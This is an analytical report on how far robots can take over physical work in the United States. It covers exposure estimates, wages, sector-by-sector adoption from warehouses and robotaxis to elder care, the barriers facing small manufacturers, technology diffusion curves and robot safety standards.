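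The study's list of exposed jobs also reflects the robots on sale now. Driving and warehouse work rank high, partly because the researchers count self-driving vehicles as robots, while nursing and general repair rank low. The two indices mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.78 across occupations, but they differ on skilled handwork. Dentists and oral surgeons score high on the abilities index and almost zero on Anthropic's. Bank tellers score higher on Anthropic's index than on the abilities index, presumably because machines already count and dispense cash. The indices also appear to differ on repair. Installation and repair jobs, which employ about 6 million Americans, score 0.92 on the abilities index, although today's robots can do little of the general repair work.

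Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not. At that pace, the share they can do would rise from 74% to only about 79% by 2036. A breakthrough in general-purpose models could speed this up, but at first it would probably let robots do familiar tasks in more places, which a count of possible tasks would largely miss.

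McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* gives a much lower figure. It estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours, with software agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). McKinsey adds that this is not a forecast of job losses.

Anthropic's researchers include tasks that robots can do only in specially arranged places. If McKinsey uses a stricter standard, that would explain most of the gap between its 13% and their 34%. McKinsey also counts each exposed hour as work for either agents or robots, while Anthropic's researchers allow the same hour to be exposed to both robots and language models. They find that about 80% of working time is exposed to at least one of the two.

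### Where robots are already used

A more concrete approach is to look at what existing robots do. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) breaks the O\*NET tasks into simpler activities and arranges them in a hierarchy of nearly 40,000 entries. It then places 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots in that hierarchy, using the IFR's counts for the robots. Factories have only about 5 million robots, so most of the 20.8 million must be service robots.

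One study found that physical activities account for only 12% of the market value of all AI in use, while activities that deal with information account for 72%. Just 1.6% of activities account for over 60% of the value. These figures are based on what customers have paid for, so they reflect cost and convenience, which both exposure indices ignore, but they miss work that nobody has yet automated.

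To predict future uses, Cai and colleagues assume that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do more specific versions of it too, though they allow for exceptions. This is reasonable for writing, since a model that writes reports can usually write emails, but much less so for physical work. Robots have welded car frames for decades and still can't weld a pipe in somebody's attic. For robots, the assumption depends on whether skills transfer to new settings, a problem that the trials in ordinary buildings suggest is still largely unsolved.

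### How much Americans earn for physical work

Employers' potential savings depend more on pay than on hours. The table gives rounded employment and average pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2023 survey, and average exposure scores from Sartor and colleagues. It covers the six most exposed job families and food service. Police officers and security guards score slightly higher than kitchen staff, but the table omits them because most of their work isn't handling things.

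| Job family | Exposure score | Workers (millions) | Average yearly pay | Total pay (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | 6.2 | $61,500 | $380 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | 0.4 | $40,000 | $20 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | 13.8 | $46,700 | $640 |
| Production | 0.98 | 8.8 | $47,600 | $420 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.92 | 6.0 | $58,500 | $350 |
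| Building and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | 4.4 | $38,300 | $170 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | 13.2 | $34,500 | $460 |
| Total | | 52.8 | $46,200 | $2,440 |

The survey counted 152 million jobs with total pay of about $9.9 trillion. Mainly physical jobs employ 35% of these workers but account for only about 25% of the pay. Using Li and colleagues' ratio of 1.45 between full costs and pay, employers spend around $3.5 trillion on these physical jobs. The survey leaves out self-employed people and most farm workers, so the true totals are somewhat larger.

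This method counts whole jobs, so it includes the hours a truck driver spends on paperwork and leaves out the lifting and carrying that nurses do. Counting tasks instead gives a higher figure. Physical tasks take up 46% of hours. At the average rate in the table, pay for those hours would come to about a third of all pay, or $3.2 trillion, and somewhat more if nurses and surgeons do much of the physical work. At the same rate, pay for the 34% of hours that demonstrated robots could cover would come to about $2.4 trillion.

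Very little of this work is worth automating yet. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff find that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, which account for around $20 billion of yearly pay. 최 gives packers and welders as examples. Robots can do 97% of packers' work and are already competitive in that occupation. They can also weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

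Legate-Yang and Massenkoff expect the competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past. Prices would fall by about 70% over that time. The price of Unitree's G1 has been falling by 8% a year, and at that rate the same cut would take about 15 years, which is still after 2036. Even if prices fell much faster, employers would still have to pay for integration and supervision.

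## Which sectors could adopt such robots first, and which would take longer?

Robots already do much of the carrying in large warehouses and mines, but very little of the work on building sites or in nursing homes. Five features of a sector explain most of the difference: how controlled the setting is, how much the objects vary, how many hours of work a year there would be for one robot, how serious a mistake would be, and how large the buyers are. The table compares eleven kinds of work on these features. The hours are rough estimates, and the other entries are judgements.

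| Sector | Setting | Objects | Hours a year | Cost of a mistake | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehousing | Owner can design it around robots | Thousands of types, mostly small | 5,000–7,000 | Low | Often very large |
| Factories | Owner can design it around robots | Few on long runs, many on short ones | 4,000–7,000 | Low if inspectors catch it | Large and small |
| Mining trucks | Private roads | Ore | 6,000–7,000 | High, but few people are nearby | Very large |
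| Robotaxis | Public streets | None to handle | 4,000–5,000 | Very high | Very large |
| Driverless freight | Public highways, fixed routes | None, if people load the truck | 4,000–6,000 | Very high | Large carriers first |
| Construction | Changes daily | Many, often heavy | 1,000–2,000 | Moderate to high | Mostly small subcontractors |
| Farming (harvest) | Outdoors, in all weather | Soft, irregular, half hidden | 500–1,500 | Low per fruit | Mostly small |
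| Food service | Cramped and shared with staff | Wet, hot, soft or sharp | 1,500–4,000 | Moderate | Chains and single restaurants |
| Commercial cleaning | Ordinary buildings | Simple for floors, varied otherwise | 2,000–3,000 | Low | Contractors of all sizes |
| Elder care | Rooms with frail people in them | People | 2,000–4,000 | Very high | Chains, small homes, families |
| Homes | Every one is different | Nearly anything | 300–1,000 | Moderate | Single households |

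Controlled settings and uniform objects make the work possible for today's robots. Long hours and large buyers make it cheaper by spreading the cost of the machine and its engineering over more work. Where mistakes are expensive, the robot has to be more reliable, and its developer needs more time to show that it is.

A sector can automate early even if some of its features make automation harder. Robotaxis drive among pedestrians and could kill them, but they don't have to handle objects, and one company can run thousands of identical cars. Elder care has plenty of work for robots and some large employers, but it would probably automate later because the robots would have to handle frail people.

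### Warehouses

Amazon has the largest known robot fleet. It says that it put its first robot to work in 2012 and that robots now help with 75% of its customer orders. Its millionth robot went to a Japanese fulfilment centre in June 2025. btw.media reports that the fleet works in more than 300 buildings, which makes an average of over 3,000 robots per building.

Most of these machines only move things. The main model, Hercules, follows a marked grid, lifts a whole shelving unit and brings it to a worker, who takes out the item by hand. A newer machine, Proteus, can drive among people. btw.media points out that the million robots differ widely in ability, so the total is not a count of robots that can fill an order by themselves.

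GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon averaged about 670 employees per facility in 2024, the fewest in at least 16 years. It also reports that packages shipped per employee rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 a year over a decade, and attributes the gain to automation. Automation can't explain the whole rise, because Amazon could not have stayed in business if each employee shipped only one package every two days. The early figure probably leaves out packages that other carriers delivered for Amazon. The fall in staff per building is better evidence of automation, though Amazon also opened many small delivery stations in those years, which would lower the average.

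Picking individual items is the newer development. Amazon uses its Vulcan arm for the top rows of the shelves, about 8 feet up, where employees need a stepladder, and for the rows just above the floor. People pick from the rows in between and handle the items Vulcan can't manage. The cost arithmetic favours this kind of partial automation. Rivière and Denain note that Vulcan operates in an area closed to people and can hardly move from its spot.

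Other warehouse companies buy robots for single tasks. The clothing company Gap uses the Stretch robot to unload boxes at its warehouses. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors with mobile robots at its largest fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half of its national online orders.

Humanoids play a much smaller part. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, a market-research page, reports that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes for the logistics firm GXO under a paid contract. A person moving three totes a minute would need about 14 weeks of full-time work to move 100,000. It matters that a customer is paying, but the amount of work is still tiny.

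### Factories

Car and electronics plants have bought industrial robots for decades and have already automated the jobs that are easiest for robots. In a car plant, robots weld and paint the body, while people fit most of the wiring, trim and seats.

Rivière and Denain describe a sceptical view of better robots, in which manufacturers have already divided their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, so few remaining jobs need a more dexterous robot. The counterargument is that cheaper and more general robots could make automation practical for small operations that can't justify a custom production line.

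Sceptics are right that engineers will already have automated the tasks with the largest savings. But millions of Americans still work in production jobs, and many spend the day handling things that conventional robots handle badly, such as cloth and cable. At CATL's battery plants, for example, humanoids plug in connectors that hang on flexible cables. People did this job before because the cables twist and sag.

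The reply depends on set-up costs. If setting up a robot for a new product costs $S$, a worker costs $w$ per hour, and the robot costs $c$ per human-equivalent hour apart from set-up, the product has to keep the robot busy for at least

$$h = \frac{S}{w - c}$$

hours of human-equivalent work before it saves money. Without integration, the $30,000 example robot from the cost comparison comes to $19.20 an hour. Against a worker who costs $30, a $20,000 set-up pays off after about 1,850 hours, nearly a full working year. A $2,000 set-up pays off after 185 hours, or less than five weeks. A workshop that makes each product for a month or two could use the second robot but not the first.

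Some evidence suggests that set-up is getting faster. The Shanghai company Agibot ran eight robots around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026 on a tablet line at the manufacturer Longcheer, where they loaded, unloaded and moved parts. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports the company's statement that the first workstation took about four months to go live and later ones took one to two weeks.

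However, the later workstations were copies, so they show that a big factory can repeat a station cheaply. A small workshop needs a cheap way to set up a different task every few weeks. The robot maker Almond came closer to that when it taught a machine to smooth its own parts in four days.

Agibot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots this year, but its head of supply chain told China Daily that the main obstacle to large-scale use is finding enough commercially viable jobs for the robots, more than building them. Yu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* that industrial use is growing but that most factory projects are still trials.

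The best-known trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts for welding over about eleven months. Figure said in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, helping to build 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds, for roughly 60% of the hours one full-time worker does in a year. The robots did production work, but conventional robot arms do the same task in many other plants. Humanoids would have to cost less to set up than those arms, or take up less floor space, to be worth using for it.

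### Mines

Large open-pit mines have routinely used driverless trucks for years. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of them in remote areas, where they run continuously with little human oversight. The mining company owns the road, can keep other people off it, and has the same hauling to do every hour of the year.

The trucks also run for longer because they don't stop for shift changes or meal breaks. Rio Tinto reported that each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than its conventional trucks, and that loading and hauling costs were about 15% lower. That saving is attractive on a machine that costs millions of dollars, but it is far smaller than the collapse in labour costs that some forecasts of cheap robots imply, because fuel, tyres and the truck itself cost the same with or without a driver.

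### Robotaxis

Google began developing driverless cars in 2009, in a project that became Waymo. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Weekly rides therefore doubled about every five months.

Robotaxi services have since expanded quickly to new places. Waymo served 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025.

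Waymo's ridership growth has slowed. eWeek thought that Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if its growth continued. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state regulatory data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. California accounts for 55% of the driverless miles Waymo had logged by June. If rides are split in the same proportion, Waymo gives around 650,000 a week in total, or somewhat more if its newer cities have grown faster. Growth slowed partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

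Waymo's cars also drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas. Taxis with human drivers also cruise empty, but a robotaxi company needs its share of empty miles to fall to recover the price of its cars.

Waymo's cars now need human help rarely compared with most robots. Remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The fleet drove 33.3 million miles in the state in those 92 days, so it needed help about once every 200 miles. If about half of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars were there, each drove about 180 miles a day, which takes 12 hours at 15 miles an hour, and needed help about once a day.

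If each call took five minutes, one helper could in theory look after more than 100 moving cars, while the example robots in the cost comparison needed one supervisor for every five. The real number of cars per helper is lower because calls bunch together. Waymo also pays people to clean, charge and recover the cars.

Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Reaching 20,000 would mean fivefold growth in 14 months, or doubling every six months, which is much faster than rides in California have been growing.

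### How safe the robotaxis are

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same cities would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over that distance. Its cars had three, which is 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but others can check much of it because the company must report its crashes to the federal road safety agency and publishes the list of reports it used. The human benchmark comes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The injury figure also includes an estimate of human crashes not reported to the police, which makes human drivers look worse, but the gap would be large even without that adjustment.

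The result has also held up as mileage has grown. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which eWeek summarizes, found 85% fewer serious injuries. By March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, the reduction in serious crashes was 94%, according to Quartz (2026). The reduction in injury crashes varies by place and was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Front-to-rear collisions fell least, by 48%, and now make up almost half of the injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so many of these are probably human drivers running into the back of a Waymo.

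Quartz notes that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record doesn't extend to a country road in snow. The cars have also driven too few miles for us to say much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance.

Waymo took 11 years from the start of the project to launch its first public service, and nearly six more to collect this much safety evidence. Developers of other robots that work among the public may also have to spend years building a safety record after their robots can do the job.

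### Driverless freight

Driverless freight is years behind driverless city driving, even though highways look easier to drive on. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, explains that a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car and travels faster than city traffic, so the software has to detect obstacles from further away and has less room for error. A broken-down truck can also block several lanes, and American law requires the driver to put out warning devices in an emergency, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. Several companies failed at driverless freight or gave up. Kodiak moved from highways to hauling sand for oil wells, where it had about 35 trucks in 2025.

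Aurora, the American leader in driverless trucking, launched driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025. A few weeks later the truck maker Paccar asked for a human observer in the cab because it was concerned about prototype parts, Trucking Dive reports. In July 2026 Aurora unveiled second-generation trucks that need no observer and are built on another maker's tractors. They cost half as much to build as the first generation, and the company plans to have 200 by the end of the year, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). The carrier Hirschbach has signed a memorandum to buy 500.

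Aurora's trucks have driven relatively few miles without a driver so far. Its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the total at 250,000 miles in January, and Paxton gives 440,000 by June. That is an increase of about 38,000 miles a month, roughly what five long-haul drivers cover. Aurora reported no collisions in which its software was at fault in the first 250,000 miles, but most human truck drivers could also cover that distance without a serious crash.

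Weather has been the other obstacle. Fog, rain and wind kept Aurora's trucks off the road about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026). American rules allow a truck driver 11 hours at the wheel between rest periods. A driverless truck that could run 20 hours a day but lost 40% of them to weather would average 12, barely more than one driver. Aurora says new software lets its trucks drive in such conditions. If it works, it may matter more to the business than the cheaper hardware.

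People still do a good part of each job. Aurora's trucks run on ten routes, counting each direction separately, mostly across Texas and on to Phoenix. Much of the freight moves between company terminals, so human drivers take it to the first terminal and deliver it from the last. A specialist may ride in the back seat on longer routes in case of a burst tyre. If Aurora's supplier keeps to its plan of 20 trucks a week, about 1,200 could be on the road by the end of 2027, compared with roughly 2 million heavy-truck drivers in the United States.

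### Construction

Building sites are difficult for robots because the work itself changes them every day. A room where a robot hung plasterboard on Monday may have cables in the way and a ladder in the doorway on Tuesday. Materials are heavy, the floor may be unfinished, and owners won't redesign a site around a machine that leaves after two weeks.

Subcontracting weakens the financial case for construction robots. A main contractor usually hires separate firms for the wiring, plumbing and plastering, and many of these have only a handful of employees. A plastering firm that bought a robot would save only on its own plastering. If the robot finished early, the benefit would go to whoever was waiting for the room, and if the electricians ran late, the robot would stand idle. Even without such delays, a firm that moves its robot every two weeks and spends two days each time on transport and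 set-up loses a fifth of the robot's working days.

Even so, demand for help is strong. Rivière and Denain say the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers, in an industry whose productivity has barely grown in decades. The machines in use each do one step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

The most promising sites resemble factories, while old houses under renovation are among the least promising. IFR has pictures of a mobile unit from the robot maker Comau that installs solar trackers, the frames that turn panels towards the sun. A solar farm may need thousands of identical frames on open ground, and a single contractor often installs them all, so the engineering can pay for itself on one project.

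### Farming

Dairy farms adopted robots early and have bought tens of thousands of milking robots. A milking robot is a stall with an arm that finds the udder with a laser or camera, cleans it and attaches the cups. The cows walk in by themselves, usually two or three times a day, so the robot can stay in one place. Each one serves about 60 cows and runs day and night all year.

Fruit is much harder for robots to harvest. A ripe strawberry may hang behind a leaf, touch an unripe one, and bruise under a light grip. The damage may not show until the fruit is in the shop. The robot has to judge ripeness in changing light, move the leaf aside and pick the berry without tearing the plant, thousands of times a day. Most robots that harvest soft fruit are still in trials or small commercial runs.

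Even a good picking robot would sit idle for most of the year. Suppose the example robot works 16 hours a day through an eight-week harvest, or about 900 hours a year. With the same purchase, integration and supervision costs as before, each human-equivalent hour would cost about $105, compared with $28.80 at 5,000 hours. Light use might make the robot last ten years instead of three, but an hour would still cost about $58, and few growers pay pickers that much.

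Growers can get around this in several ways. A contractor could follow the harvest from south to north with a fleet of robots, as combine-harvester crews have long done with grain in North America. Greenhouses stretch the season and give the robot level floors and plants in rows. Developers have also made faster progress on jobs that don't involve touching the crop, such as using cameras to find weeds and spray only those. These sprayers attach to equipment the farmer already owns, so they don't have to earn back the price of a whole robot.

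### Kitchens and cleaning crews

A restaurant kitchen combines several of the hardest problems for robots. Food is wet, soft and never quite the same shape, and the timing has to be right. Rivière and Denain's best example of a working robot cook is Zippy, a pair of arms that some chefs, one with two Michelin stars, use to fry meat at about 60% of human speed. In the demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Most restaurants need their cooks for only a few hours around lunch and dinner, so a robot would be idle for much of the day.

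Large canteens and food factories are easier to automate because they make the same dish for hundreds of people. The most widespread robots in food service do jobs other than cooking, such as delivery. Uber Eats has used wheeled delivery robots in parts of Japan since about early 2024. They travel at about 7 km/h, slightly faster than a pedestrian, and occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Drones deliver food in Charlotte and Dallas. All these services cover small areas.

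In commercial cleaning, machines that scrub floors are among the best-selling service robots, because a supermarket floor is flat, large and needs cleaning every night. Almost everything else a cleaner does involves handling objects, which is harder to automate. Loki Robotics says its wheeled robot has worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with remote operators handling many of the unusual cases. It can take a rubbish bag out of the building by lift, but it has one arm and can't tie the bag, and it takes about ten times as long as a person. At that speed, the example robot would cost more than $140 per human-equivalent hour, while an American cleaner earns about $18 an hour.

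Mistakes in cleaning do little harm, though, and offices are empty at night, so a slow robot wouldn't get in anyone's way. If robots became three or four times faster, cleaning could quickly move up the order of adoption. Hotels look especially suitable, since a large one has hundreds of nearly identical rooms, all of which need cleaning on most days.

### Elder care

Helping someone from a bed to a chair takes a few minutes, and mistakes can injure them. Old skin tears easily, and a grip firm enough to hold a person up may be enough to hurt. A carer feels the person's weight shift, notices a wince, and slows down or stops. Today's robots have little sense of touch and would miss many of these signs.

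An accident in care work costs far more than a carer's hourly wage. Suppose a robot moves five people an hour, drops one in every 10,000, and each fall costs $40,000, about the price of treating a broken hip in the United States. Falls would add $20 an hour to the cost of using the robot, minus the cost of the falls that happen with human carers. To show with 95% confidence that a robot drops fewer than one person in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 transfers without a fall, and the trials would have to include frail people.

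Care home residents would also have to agree to a robot's help, and their consent can change from one task or moment to the next. A resident may accept help with breakfast but refuse to let a machine wash her, or change her mind halfway through. Someone with dementia may not understand what the machine is. Carers deal with this by talking, waiting and trying again later. If a robot carried on after a resident refused, that would be assault, however gentle it was.

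Robots in care work mostly do not handle people's bodies. Nursing homes in Japan, where the government has subsidised care technology for years, use sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, and lifting aids that a carer operates. In hospitals, Aethon's T3 carries supplies between floors at under 3 km/h, and WHILL's self-driving wheelchairs take passengers through Narita Airport. Nursing homes could use both kinds of machine with little change. They would save carers some fetching and walking, but carers would still do the washing, dressing and lifting.

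### Homes

Robots that vacuum and mow have sold in the millions, and Rivière and Denain put that market at about $10 billion a year. Each does one job that is mostly moving around, and a missed corner does no harm. A robot that could do the other chores would have to work in homes, which vary more than any other setting and which owners keep changing. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or moving the sofa.

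The other obstacle is that households have little work for a robot. Two hours of chores a day come to about 700 hours a year, a seventh of what a warehouse robot might do. A family also bears the full cost alone and can't employ a technician. 1X's NEO, the most ambitious current product, still needs remote help from a stranger who can see inside the home.

Families may send some chores out to businesses that use robots before they have a capable robot at home. DYNA's machines fold towels for commercial laundries, where thousands of similar items arrive every day. If they learn to handle ordinary clothes, a laundry that collects and returns families' washing could run one robot for 5,000 hours a year on work from hundreds of homes. Each family would pay for a small share of the machine, and the robot would not have to navigate their homes.

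## What slows adoption once a robot works and pays?

Robots that weld and stack pallets have worked reliably for decades, but most American factories still don't have one. In 2019, 11.1% of the plants in the Census Bureau's annual manufacturing survey had at least one robot, and those plants employed 25.7% of manufacturing workers (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023, *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*).

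*The Robots Nobody Bought*, an article in the newsletter The Body Problem, discusses two newer sources, a 2023 survey of firms and the 2022 census of manufacturing plants.

| Group | Share with robots |
|---|---|
| All US firms | 1.3% |
| Manufacturing firms | 8.3% |
| All manufacturing plants | 6.4% |
| Plants with five workers or fewer | 1.6% |
| Plants with 1,000 workers or more | 41% |

The drop from 11.1% of plants to 6.4% probably reflects which plants were surveyed rather than a fall in robot use. The annual survey goes only to the larger third of plants, so a census that reaches more small ones would find a lower share. The plants with robots still employed about a quarter of manufacturing workers in 2022.

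In the 2023 survey, seven in ten firms said robots didn't apply to their business. That is surely true of a dental practice, but 55% of manufacturers gave the same answer. Some of them must make things that no robot on sale can handle, while others may have looked at what installation involves and decided against it.

Among firms that thought robots applied to them, about one in five of the smallest used them, compared with about four in five of the largest. For specialised software, the shares were 78% and 92%. The figures for the largest firms are rough because they come from a few hundred companies, but the gap in robot use is much too wide to be noise. Small firms readily buy new technology when it doesn't have to be adapted to their particular workplace.

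### The missing robots

For *Manufacturing in America*, Berger, Sanneman and colleagues (2020) interviewed owners and managers at 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona between 2018 and 2020. Thirty-four of the companies had fewer than 500 employees. One Ohio car-parts supplier, which Japanese owners had taken over, had 105 robots. The researchers counted five robots bought in total by the other small and mid-sized firms in five years.

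Nearly all of these companies had recently bought other equipment, such as computer-controlled machine tools or laser cutters. The researchers had picked many of them because they had doubled their revenue and added staff between 2004 and 2008, so a random sample might have had even fewer robots. Suzanne Berger of MIT and her colleague Benjamin Armstrong later named the finding in *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022).

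Berger and Armstrong's main explanation is small batches. Most of the firms make many different parts for many customers, so few operations repeat for long enough to pay for a robot. Several owners wanted a robot and were waiting for a big enough order. Even a big order may not last. Gent Machine in Cleveland, for example, lost an eight-year contract to make fasteners for Tesla. Berger and Armstrong found that large manufacturers in Germany and Japan commit to their suppliers for longer, which may partly explain why those countries have more robots per worker.

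A firm can lose money on setting up a robot if the customer cancels early, even when the expected saving is good. Suppose the set-up for one part takes nine months to pay back, and the customer has a 5% chance of cancelling each month. The firm then has a 37% chance of losing money on the set-up, compared with 5% if it pays back in one month.

Firms also need someone to install the robots. Most of the managers who had dealt with integrators, the companies that do this work, spoke badly of them, and one chief executive believed that they sell a customer's solutions to its competitors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an area with at least one integrator was 20–25 percentage points more likely to be a "robot hub", a place with far more robots than its industries would predict. Integrators also set up where the customers are, so this doesn't show how many robots a new integrator would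 bring to an area.

Old equipment that still works also slows adoption. One metalworking firm runs milling machines from the 1940s beside new computer-controlled ones, and buys more of the old machines when other companies close. The old machines take about 20 hours to set up for each job, but they are precise, fast and paid for. If a typical machine lasts 20 years and firms add robots only when they replace a machine, half of the machines will still have no robot after ten years, however good robots become.

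Installing a robot also takes up managers' time, which small firms have little of. An Arizona company spent almost seven years working out which one operation its robot could do well, and blamed its own overconfidence. Factories often have to change how they work before a robot is useful. A manager at a multinational told Berger and colleagues that customers ask for AI before they have a standard process, and that digital systems then give them "connected chaos". A manufacturer's own customers can also delay adoption by years. The US Navy urged one supplier to buy a welding robot, then took four years to certify its welds.

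Cost alone doesn't explain the gap in robot adoption between small and large firms. ITIF's *A Time to Act* (2025), a think tank report, reports that companies with 150 to 200 employees recover the cost of a robot in 1.2 to 2 years, while somewhat larger companies take 2 to 5. Those figures presumably come from firms whose work suited a robot, so they may not hold for other small firms. Firms also buy robots for reasons that a wage comparison leaves out. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) reports that 50.8% of robot users wanted to automate work that people did, and over 40% wanted better quality.

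### How long technologies take to spread

A new technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the share of users over time follows an S-shaped curve. Economists often describe it with the logistic equation:

$$s(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of firms using the technology in year $t$, $K$ is the share that will ever use it, $t_0$ is the year when half of those have adopted it, and $r$ determines how fast adoption spreads. Adoption takes about $4.4/r$ years to rise from 10% to 90% of $K$.

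There are two common explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. One is that firms learn from firms that already use the technology, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows when few non-users remain. The other is that firms differ in size and wages. As the technology gets cheaper, it becomes worthwhile for more of them, and adoption is fastest when it becomes worthwhile for firms in the middle, where most firms are. American robot data fit both explanations. Large plants adopt first, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a plant is more likely to have robots if others in its area and industry do.

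Electric motors in American factories are a good historical case. Warren Devine's 1983 history, *From Shafts to Wires*, puts their share of the power that drove factory machinery at under 5% in 1899, about 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. That corresponds to an $r$ of roughly 0.14, or about 30 years to go from 10% to 90%.

The delay had much to do with buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that owners were slow to make these changes partly because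 their old plants were still usable.

If learned robots followed the same curve, started in 5% of plants in 2026 and could eventually be used in every plant, they would reach about 18% of plants by 2036. At twice the pace, they would reach about 46%. The forecast therefore depends on both the growth rate $r$ and the ceiling $K$. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, but six decades later only 6.4% of American plants had one. This looks more like a low ceiling than an early stage of electrification, because conventional robots suit only long production runs. Learned control could raise that ceiling.

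### Would learned robots spread faster?

The usual argument for faster adoption is that robots will become cheaper to switch between tasks. If set-up were quick, a small firm buying a robot would no longer have to rely on one customer's order to justify the purchase.

Making robots easier to program has had only modest effects on adoption before. In 2008 Universal Robots sold its first collaborative arm, which was light enough to work near people and which operators could program by moving it by hand. Fifteen years later, such arms made up only about a tenth of the industrial robots installed worldwide. Berger and Armstrong found that the arms were still too hard to reprogram for firms that make many different products. Learned models simplify programming further, but a robot cell still needs a gripper, a way to bring in parts and a safety assessment.

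During the pandemic, many firms suddenly wanted to operate with fewer people on site. Matt Beane, who studies automation at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a colleague sampled more than twenty companies. UC Santa Barbara's *Why COVID Is Not Driving a Robot Revolution* reports that the companies mostly chose what Beane calls plug-and-play automation, small equipment that arrives quickly and is easy to buy. This was bad for robot makers then, but it suggests strong demand for a robot that a firm could install in a day.

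Robots could also spread faster if firms rented them. The Bulwark's *Rent-a-Robot and Our Tight Labor Market* describes companies such as Formic that rent robots to small and medium-sized firms. Renting moves the risk of a cancelled order to the rental company, which can send the arm to another customer but can't reuse the engineering it did for the first site. If fitting a robot to a station costs $60,000 and the customer signs up for one year of single shifts, or 2,000 hours, the rental company has to charge $30 an hour for the fitting alone. If fitting costs $10,000, the charge falls to $5. Hourly rental therefore works for small firms only once fitting is cheap, and learned control would have to provide most of that saving.

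Skilled people may remain scarce. Ryan Kelly of the Association for Manufacturing Technology said in *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (Aeppel, 2021) that much new software made robots easier to program, but there were "not nearly enough people to do that work". This shortage should ease somewhat, because recording demonstrations takes less training than writing robot code.

On balance, learned robots should spread faster than conventional ones, perhaps much faster in firms with a few hundred employees. Plants with about 100 to 500 workers already spend the most on robots, accounting for $1.4 billion of the $3.9 billion that American manufacturers spent in a year, according to The Body Problem. Plant data that could confirm this forecast will take years to arrive. The Census Bureau published its 2022 figures in August 2025, so on the same timetable the 2027 figures would appear in 2030.

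### Safety standards

Before a robot starts work, someone has to show that it won't hurt the people around it. Industry's main reference is ISO 10218, an international standard with one part for the robot and another for the whole installation. The 2025 edition, the first full revision since 2011, specifies how reliable safety functions such as emergency stops have to be and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also includes the rules for contact between robots and people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

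Those contact rules limit how fast a robot can move near people. The older document treats a collision as a mass hitting a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}$$

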